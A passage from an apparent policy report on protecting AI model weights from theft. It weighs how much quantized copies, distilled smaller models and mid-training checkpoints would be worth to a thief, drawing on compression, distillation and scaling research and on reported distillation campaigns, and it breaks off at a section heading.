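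Quantized copies can also do worse on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, scores fell by less than 1% for 8-bit copies and by 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9% for three 4-bit methods. The worst method is the default in some widely used software. With it, Llama-3.1 70B's score fell by 59% on a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages, while the score of Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, rose by 0.6%. Losses were often larger in languages other than English. The K2 team cautions that its own short tests do not establish accuracy at the longest inputs the models accept.

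Rounding can also make a model wordier. Lian and colleagues found that calibrated 4-bit copies of the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 4% to 14% more reasoning on average, and 3-bit copies 19% to 60% more. Liu and colleagues found no increase in length when the loss of accuracy was small, but they did find one with more aggressive rounding. Longer output costs more to produce, so a heavily quantized copy saves a thief less in running costs than its size suggests.

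Most of these losses are too small or too unpredictable to count as protection. Llama's 4-bit copy was poor at long documents, but a developer can't assume that a 4-bit copy of its own model would be, and a thief who wants help with short, hard questions wouldn't care.

### When the 4-bit file is the flagship

Some developers now train their models to work at 4-bit precision and release them that way, rather than compressing them after training. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes three such models: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a release by DeepSeek. All three store their mixture-of-experts blocks, which hold most of the parameters, at about 4 bits. They keep parts such as the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, at higher precision. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) names several smaller models that also come with quantized weights,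 including one from MiniMax.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. NVIDIA's page on the model says Moonshot trained it for that precision from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. At 4 bits, the weights alone need at least 1.4 terabytes, nearly twice the size of K2-Horizon's largest 16-bit file. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, so a model with weights of about 4 bits can apparently come near the frontier.

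These models have no better 16-bit version stored somewhere safer. Expanding the 4-bit file to 16 bits would make it four times larger without improving the model's answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights during training. Those are useful for continuing the run, but customers use the 4-bit weights.

DeepSeek also uses the 4-bit weights to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so that the model behaves as it later will for customers. The training systems therefore hold copies of the unreleased model at its final precision well before launch. The same training covers the teacher and reference models from which the final model learns.

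Closed companies rarely say what precision they use to serve their models. RAND's 2024 report on weight security noted that the effective size of weights is uncertain because operators often serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. If a closed developer adopts native 4-bit training, a policy that reserves the strictest protection for "full-precision weights" could give the deployed model weaker protection.

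### Compression designed for theft

Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can rebuild the model slowly after taking it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small the file could become when slow rebuilding is acceptable. The method represents short runs of weights by entries in a shared table, then expands the file and retrains the model on public text to repair the damage from compression.

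Qwen2-1.5B, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, scored 54.9% on MMLU, only 1.6 points below the uncompressed model's 56.5%. The retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as the original training. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, roughly the score expected from guessing, so the ability came from the compressed file. The paper reports 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

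MMLU also did not capture some of the damage. On ordinary web text, the average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the compressed model typically gave the correct token about a third less probability.

Qwen2-7B scored 48.5% when compressed to 1.52 bits, compared with 70.5% uncompressed. Since guessing gives 25%, the compressed copy kept only about half of the original's advantage over chance. Its score was still well ahead of the 34.0% that AQLM, an established compression method, achieved at the same size. But it did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits, whose file is about a sixth of the size, so a thief would have been better off with the smaller model.

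The larger model was retrained on 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, and might have recovered further with more. At 3 bits it reached 65.5%, no better than the established method's 65.6%. Retraining had an advantage mainly at the smallest sizes.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this figure on the squared difference between the original and restored weights, and did not test the capabilities of the compressed Llama models, citing limited resources. A small squared error is poor evidence that a model works, because the error depends on how large the original weights were. If typical weights are around 0.01, replacing them all with zero gives a mean squared error of only about 0.0001, though the model would be useless.

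The paper's most quoted conclusion, that compression could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days, assumes that a GPT-4-sized model is compressed 32-fold, to half a bit per parameter. The nearest setting with a capability test is Qwen2-1.5B at 0.58 bits, which scored 48.4% on MMLU. A frontier model might compress better, since larger models in the study showed less weight error, or it might lose the long reasoning that makes it worth stealing. Neither model in the capability tests was close to the frontier, and MMLU doesn't require long reasoning.

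The team tried three defences. One was fine-tuning the model to resist compression, which raised the attacker's cost by only 3% to 10%. Another was repeatedly transforming the stored weights so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together, but the transformations could be reversed.

The third defence, a forensic watermark, worked better. It slightly changes selected weights to encode a 128-bit message, which can record when and on which server a copy was made. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor, and the team could still read the full message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. The test did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

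A watermark can help a developer identify a stolen model and trace which copy leaked, though it doesn't prevent theft. This is especially useful for quantized copies, which tend to be stored on many serving machines at once. Before relying on a watermark, a developer should check that it survives fine-tuning and rounding to 4 bits and below.

### Whether a quantized copy can have weaker protection

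An 8-bit or 4-bit copy of a large model is worth nearly as much to a thief as the original. In the invented example from the previous section, a competitor without any stolen file would have to spend $400 million to match the flagship. If repairing a 4-bit copy cost $5 million, the copy would be worth almost 99% as much as the flagship. It would also probably cross the same dangerous-capability thresholds, since losing a point or so on a benchmark is unlikely to make a dangerous model safe.

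A quantized copy is riskier than the original because the smaller file is easier to move and run, and because operators tend to spread copies over more machines. The Mistral model that leaked in early 2024 was a quantized copy.

Copies at 3 or 2 bits are harder to judge because published results range from almost no loss of performance to complete collapse. The selectively quantized 2.7-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 shows that a much smaller file can keep nearly all of the original's performance. The sensible default is to protect such copies as strictly as the flagship until tests show that they need less protection.

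Those tests should cover the hardest and longest tasks the flagship can do, along with any dangerous capability that concerns the developer. Testers should also seriously try to repair the copy, first by retraining it on public text and then on answers bought from the flagship, because a thief could try both. Weaker protection is reasonable if the repaired copy does no better than a free open-weight model, but a low bit count alone doesn't justify it.

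## Distilled models and smaller siblings

A distilled model is trained on a flagship model's outputs and, unlike a quantized copy, usually has far fewer parameters than the flagship. Developers make distilled models because they cost less to run, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the practice as routine at frontier companies.

Some smaller siblings are made without distillation, and others combine it with ordinary training. A stolen sibling's worth depends on how capable it is and how much of that capability the thief could have bought through an ordinary account.

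### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the teacher reads the same text as the student, and the student trains to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position as

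loss = −τ² × Σ softmax(teacher's logits ÷ τ) × log softmax(student's logits ÷ τ)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The temperature, τ, controls how much the less likely tokens count. If the teacher's logits for three candidate tokens are 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2 they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The factor τ² keeps the training corrections at about the same size when the temperature changes. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with a temperature of 1.

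Researchers don't agree on why distillation works so well. One explanation is that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are also informative. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Sydney" 5% and "banana" almost nothing, which conveys more than the single word "Canberra" does. The student certainly receives much more information this way. The models in *Ministral 3* (2026), a small family from the French company Mistral AI, have a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, so the teacher supplies 131,000 numbers at every position.

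### Learning from written answers or graded attempts

A simpler method needs only the teacher's written answers, so anyone who can query the teacher can use it. The student trains to predict those answers one token at a time, like any other text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that "distillation" now usually means this method, though "synthetic data" would describe it better.

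Training on the teacher's text has a weakness, which *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls a mismatch between training and use. In training, the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it makes an early mistake, it must then continue a kind of text that was rare in its training.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for each token as

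reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives its chosen token a probability of 30%. If the teacher gives the same token 60%, the reward is +0.69, and training makes the student more likely to choose it again. If the teacher gives it 3%, the reward is −2.30. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem may give it a single score for the final answer.

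According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student chose. Other versions compare several likely tokens or the whole vocabulary, which takes more of the teacher's time. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method during mid-training. The student continues passages of training text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step. This does not require an answer key.

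*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that on-policy training, which uses text the student writes, isn't always better for distilling a strong model into a weak one. It separates the effect of who writes the text from the effects of the loss and the learning rate, which earlier comparisons had often changed at the same time. On-policy training also costs more, so a competitor limited to the teacher's text may lose less than the theory suggests.

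### Cutting a large model down

A developer can also build the student out of parts of the teacher. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes model families in which the developer trains only the largest model from scratch. The developer makes the others by pruning, which means removing the parts that seem to matter least, and then using distillation to recover lost performance.

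Mistral's engineers made three successively smaller models by pruning and distillation. They started with Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, removed the layers whose outputs were smallest relative to their inputs, and narrowed the remaining layers. They then trained the result to match the original's output probabilities, which produced a 14-billion-parameter model. They pruned that model to 8 billion parameters and then to 3 billion, using the original model as the teacher each time. The students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both trained in the ordinary way.

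Heavier pruning can do lasting damage to a model's abilities. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a version of Llama 3.1 that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the unpruned model as its teacher. The pruned model kept 49% of the original's score on school-level word problems and 34% on a programming test. The paper treats this result as only suggestive because the model differs in several ways from those in its controlled experiments. The 2024 work found that narrowing layers preserved accuracy better than removing them.

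### What the developer has that a customer lacks

Someone who holds the flagship weights can use all of these methods. A customer usually receives only text, and so cannot match the full probabilities, have the flagship score the student's attempts token by token, or prune the flagship.

The text may also be incomplete, because some developers hide the long trace in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI hides these traces by default and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open Olmo 3 models, thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that finding good questions is now often harder than getting the answers. A developer already has a large stock of questions.

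Developers can also choose among unreleased versions of a model as the teacher, while outsiders can learn only from whichever version is on sale. Mistral's engineers compared two internal versions of their larger Medium 3 model as teachers for fine-tuning. The version that had been through preference training was always substantially better, and the advantage persisted after the student had its own preference training. In pretraining, a post-trained teacher produced students that were better at mathematics and code but hardly any better at general knowledge.

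### How size and data limit a student

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, to find out what determines a student's quality. In simplified notation, their scaling law is

Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

Lₛ and Lₜ are the prediction errors of the student and the teacher. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. G depends on the teacher's error and on how that error compares with the error the same student would have reached through ordinary training. The law matched the observed errors to within about 1%.

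The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's error. A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point, the teacher becomes too hard to imitate and the student gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. Mistral's engineers saw this in pretraining, where Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Medium 3. In post-training, the stronger model was the better teacher.

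Ordinary training matched distillation whenever the student model had enough data and computing power. Distillation was more efficient when these were limited, provided the teacher model already existed or had other uses. It therefore reduces the computing power needed to train a small model but doesn't raise the limit that size places on the model's capability. A thief who steals a small sibling can keep training it, but can't expect it to become as capable as the flagship.

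The experiments used English web text, and their largest model is tiny by frontier standards. They measured prediction error in pretraining, and the law doesn't predict how well a student model will handle a day-long software task.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known comparison dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 along with several distilled models trained on R1's written reasoning. Most started as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so some of their ability came from Alibaba's pretraining. The table combines R1's scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the distilled models' scores as collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that good models now solve fairly easily, and AIME is the harder school competition described earlier.

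| Model | Parameters | Share of teacher's size | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 100% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 4.8% | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 2.1% | 93.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 1.0% | 92.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 0.2% | 83.9% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, the easier test, and 70% on the harder one. The smallest student kept 86% and 36%. An auditor who looked only at MATH-500 would conclude that the 7-billion-parameter student was almost as good as R1, at a hundredth of the size.

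Even so, training on R1's text alone transferred much of a difficult skill. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, without R1's answers, the model reached only 47.0% on AIME. Other teams then used reinforcement learning to improve the published students. Skywork's version of the 32-billion-parameter student reached 79.7%, level with R1, and its mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter student reached 69.8%, up from 55.5%. A thief could do the same with a stolen student, so its score when stolen may understate what it can do after more training on one subject.

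The amount of teacher text needed depends on the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of worked solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the Qwen model scored 87.0% on a mathematics test and 60.1% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 91.4% and 59.6% scored by DeepSeek's student. On AIME problems, the Qwen model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's student scored 83.3%. Scores on so few problems are noisy, but that gap is too wide to be due to chance.

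### Skills transfer better than knowledge

Ministral 3 allows a more recent comparison across several subjects. The scores below are for base models, before post-training.

| Test | Teacher, 24 billion | Student, 14 billion | Student, 8 billion | Student, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
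| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Questions from web searches (NaturalQS) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| Mathematics in images (MathVista) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

All three students beat their teacher at mathematics, which shows that a narrow skill can fit in a much smaller model. It doesn't show that pruning helps, because the students had further training and perhaps better data. Facts take up more room than a narrow skill does. The smallest student kept 75% of its teacher's trivia score and 64% of its teacher's score on web questions, where a model can't work out an answer it hasn't stored. Its score on mathematics in images was less than half its teacher's.

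None of these tests involves hours of work. The R1 students' larger losses on AIME suggest that performance on long tasks would drop too, but this is an inference. To find out what its small model could do in an attacker's hands, a developer has to test that model on long tasks.

How much of a dangerous capability survives distillation depends on the subject. Writing software exploits is a fairly narrow skill, and such skills often survive. Help with a biological weapon may depend more on broad knowledge, which small student models lose sooner. A thief could make up for some of that loss by giving the model a search tool, so evaluators should test the model with one.

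### Small and large products

Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, whom Helen Toner cites in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. In an earlier generation of Anthropic's models, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus. Interconnects attributes much of that lead to internal distillation from Opus checkpoints, but gives no source.

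Price and performance don't reveal how a developer trained a model. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Cost per task depends on prices and answer length as well as model size, so the figure isn't evidence that Sol is a distilled Astra or that it has 15% as many parameters.

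A cheap model in the current generation can equal the top model of a recent one, so anyone who steals its weights gets roughly what the older flagship's weights would have given them. If the older flagship needed strict protection because of what it could do, the cheap model probably does too, unless defences or open-weight models have caught up since. Developers do set different security standards within a family, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a lower standard than its larger models, but they should base that decision on tests of the small model itself rather than its place in the current price list.

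A small sibling may also help someone improve a bigger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a larger model on the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning. The method appeals to developers because reinforcement learning costs much less on a small model. It also means that the two versions of the small model can be worth more to a thief together than either is alone.

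### Distillation by paying customers

A thief can distil a flagship model that is for sale without stealing any files. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
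| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents that write code, tool use |

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases information from other firms. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, evidently because a more recent model is more useful as a teacher.

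The US government took up the issue soon afterwards. In an April memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports.

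On September 8, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

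Reasoning traces are especially valuable to thieves. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

### How much the campaigns contribute

Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extract from American models. In the September advisory, as CyberScoop describes it, the agencies go further and infer from the scale of the activity that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Just Security likewise concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

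Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have much effect on a major model. He estimates that the other two companies together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of demonstrations used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and he accepts that it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

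Lambert's main argument is that a teacher's answers help most in early fine-tuning, especially in a subject that is new to the student. The long reinforcement learning stage that follows, in which the model has to generate its own attempts, now accounts for more of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning datasets have struggled to use the most capable models, and that a smaller one sometimes works better. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have taught GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

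Other writers mostly agree. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls frontier models' text a fantastic starting point for reasoning but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the models they distill would be a temporary setback, felt most by companies without a large technology business behind them.

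Neither side has the evidence to settle it. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, but is a poor measure of how much their models gained. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, which only the accused companies can do. Even they might find it hard to separate the effects. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some ability indirectly, though the company denies adding such text on purpose in the final phase of pretraining. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and Lambert builds open models that rely on synthetic data.

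On balance, the sceptics have the better case about overall progress. The models distilled from R1 show that training on text can transfer a narrow skill quickly, but a company still has to pretrain a large model and run its own reinforcement learning to compete with a flagship. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, but can't be used to steal a whole model.

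### What a stolen student adds

The distilled model in the earlier invented example was worth only 10% as much as the flagship, but stealing a distilled model lets a thief do some things that an account doesn't. The thief can read the model's full probabilities, have it score another model's attempts, and train away its refusals, all with no risk that the developer will notice and close the account. Mistral's pretraining results also suggest that a mid-sized model can teach small models better than a flagship would.

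A stolen student's share of value is larger when the flagship isn't on sale. Suppose the competitor in the example couldn't buy the flagship's answers and would have to spend $600 million to match it. If the stolen student cut that to $450 million, its share of value would be 25%. Distilled models of an unreleased or restricted flagship therefore need stricter protection than the same files would after a general release. The restriction may also be a sign that the flagship is dangerous, since developers often limit access to models with strong cyber or biological capabilities.

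After a small sibling is released, weaker protection can be reasonable if stealing it would give a thief little beyond what customers can already buy and it falls below every dangerous-capability threshold. Before weakening protection, the developer should test the model with its refusals removed and after further training on the dangerous subject, because Skywork's results show how much a published student model can improve on a single skill.

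## Earlier training checkpoints

Unlike a distilled model, a checkpoint has as many parameters as the flagship, so its size doesn't limit what further training can achieve. Its value to a thief depends on how much work the developer still had to do after saving it, and how hard that work would be for an outsider.

### What a checkpoint contains

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint from Olmo-core, the software used to train the open Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit. The weights take up 4 bytes per parameter and the optimizer's state another 8, so a checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 gibibytes, of which 621 are weights. Everything else, including the step counter, the position in the training data, the run's settings and a list of its data files, takes up less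 than a tenth of a gibibyte.

Those 8 bytes hold the two running averages that optimizers such as AdamW maintain for every weight. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, g, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. With typical settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps, the optimizer then computes

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

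v = 0.95 × old v + 0.05 × g²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m ÷ √v

The first average, m, tracks the direction recent gradients have pushed the weight, and v tracks how large its gradients usually are. The learning rate scales every weight's movement. Without m and v, a resumed run has to rebuild both averages from a few noisy gradients, and large steps in the meantime can damage the model.

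The weights carry nearly all of a checkpoint's value, because the K2 team restarted training without the optimizer's state, even though *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential to a successful restart. At 16 bits, the weights take up a sixth of the full checkpoint's space, so an egress limit based on the size of full checkpoints would be too high to stop someone from taking the weights alone.

The settings and the list of data files are tiny, but they partly describe how the developer trained the model. That information could be useful even to a competitor who never runs the model.

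### How often training systems save one

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a South Korean model with 102 billion parameters, on a cluster of 504 graphics processors. Over 55 days, the system saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each. During most of pretraining, it saved one every 2.2 hours. Storage use grew by about 510 terabytes, mainly because of checkpoints. That is enough space for about 390 of them, so most apparently stayed in the storage where they were first saved.

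Engineers choose the interval by weighing the time spent saving against the work lost when a machine fails. A standard formula gives the best interval as

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

At 18 seconds per save and 56 hours between failures, the optimal interval between saves is 45 minutes. Lablup calculates that the run lost 2.2% of its time at the longer interval, and the same formula gives a loss of about 1.3% at the optimum. Engineers therefore have a financial reason to save more often, especially on larger clusters, which fail more often. A security team will probably find it easier to limit how many checkpoints the system retains than how many it saves.

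### How capability grows along a run

Researchers can study this only with models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, a model family released in 2023, was the usual choice for years, but its largest model scores around chance on MMLU. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, announced a successor with 1,707 checkpoints from five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 provide the best published record for larger models.

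*How2Everything* (2026) tests checkpoints on 7,000 practical goals, from cooking a stew to maintaining a turnstile. For each goal, the checkpoint writes a list of steps, and a second model judges whether the list contains a critical failure. The table shows the percentage of lists without one.

| Point in training | Olmo 2, 32 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Olmo 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
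| 5% | 8.6 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| 60% | 15.0 | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| 80% | 15.6 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| End of pretraining | 17.7 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
| After mid-training | 35.5 | 24.9 | 35.2 |
| Finished model | 40.6 | 30.2 | 42.5 |

The finished model in the last column is the later Olmo 3.1. A second set of Olmo 3 checkpoints in the same paper scored up to five points higher or lower at similar stages, so small differences mean little.

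All three models gained more than half of their pretraining score in the first tenth of the run and improved more slowly over the rest of it. The short stages after pretraining added a lot, and Olmo 2's score doubled in mid-training alone.

Later checkpoints aren't always better. The smaller Olmo 3 model did not improve on this test in the last 40% of pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that the larger model's checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalizes better than its checkpoint from 4.9 trillion.

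### What the loss law predicts at half the tokens

Developers usually follow a run through its loss, the average prediction error. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) quotes E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285.

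For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, the formula gives

1.693 + 0.112 + 0.096 = 1.901

With half the tokens, only the last term changes:

1.693 + 0.112 + 0.117 = 1.922

The loss is 1.1% higher, so the half-trained model typically gives the correct token about 2% less probability. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula to part of the same data, and its values imply a smaller gap of 0.4%. Both fits come from much smaller runs, so they are only a rough guide to a model of this size.

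In the practical test above, Olmo 3's score around the middle of pretraining was about a quarter below its score at the end of pretraining and more than 40% below the finished model's. An auditor who looked only at loss might miss this gap and treat a half-trained checkpoint as nearly equivalent to the flagship.

### Why loss understates the gap

A real halfway checkpoint is worse than the loss law suggests, partly because the law describes runs whose learning rate has finished declining. Developers start with a high learning rate, taking large steps that make fast progress but leave the weights jumping around a good solution, and then lower it so that the weights settle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model's learning rate fell along a smooth curve to about a tenth of its peak, and was still more than half the peak halfway through the run.

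A thief could improve a mid-run checkpoint with fairly little compute by continuing the run for a while with a falling learning rate. In the experiments in *ArchSpace* (2026), the learning rate falls only during the last fifth of the training steps. A developer who tests a mid-run checkpoint as saved will therefore underestimate what a thief could get from it, and should first continue training it with a falling learning rate.

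The second reason is that developers save their best data for late in training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, mid-training used 100 billion tokens per run, under 2% of what the model had already been trained on, and took a day and a half of the roughly 47 days of base-model training. In that stage, the model's average score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on mathematics tests and from 29.8 to 39.7 on programming tests. The smaller model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The mid-training data included instructions and worked reasoning, so a modern base model has already had some of the training that used to come later.

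Part of the larger model's gain came from averaging. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice with different random seeds. The two resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, while a model made by averaging their weights scored 69.7. Averaging takes almost no compute, so a thief with several late checkpoints may be able to make a model better than any of them.

Post-training accounts for the rest of the gap. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 43% on the MATH benchmark as a base model and 96% when finished, while its MMLU score rose from 76% to 85%. The two versions were tested under different conditions, and the finished model could write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Even so, the base model evidently had most of the finished model's knowledge but only part of its skill in using it.

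### What the holder of a base model must add

A thief with a base model needs questions, demonstrations, a way to score answers, computing power, and staff who know how to combine them. DeepSeek has published the computing cost of turning a base model into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports it as the equivalent of $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. If those were the only costs, stealing the base model would save the thief about 95% of the total.

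The saving is probably smaller, because the cost of a successful run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Ai2's *omai compute now live* cites an internal estimate that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work. If that held for R1's post-training, the full cost would be about $1.6 million. A thief who steals the base model avoids the failed pretraining experiments but still faces failed post-training ones. Ettinger and colleagues found post-training less predictable than pretraining, and had to run each post-training stage several times to find settings that suited the model.

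Post-training also seems to be growing relative to base training. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model first took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Ai2 then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1. That extension and the fine-tuning on demonstrations together used at least 14% as much processor time as the base model, compared with about 5% for R1, measured by cost. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing power.

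Figures from two open developers that count differently don't establish a trend, and closed companies rarely publish the split. But if post-training came to cost as much as everything before it, stealing a base model would save a thief only about half the total cost, and checkpoints from late in post-training would become much more valuable.

A thief who stole an early checkpoint would get a worse model and also gain less from post-training it. *How2Everything* applies the same post-training recipe to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations added between 3 and 5 points at every stage, but reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a checkpoint from 10% of the way through and 20.3 to the final one.

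### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

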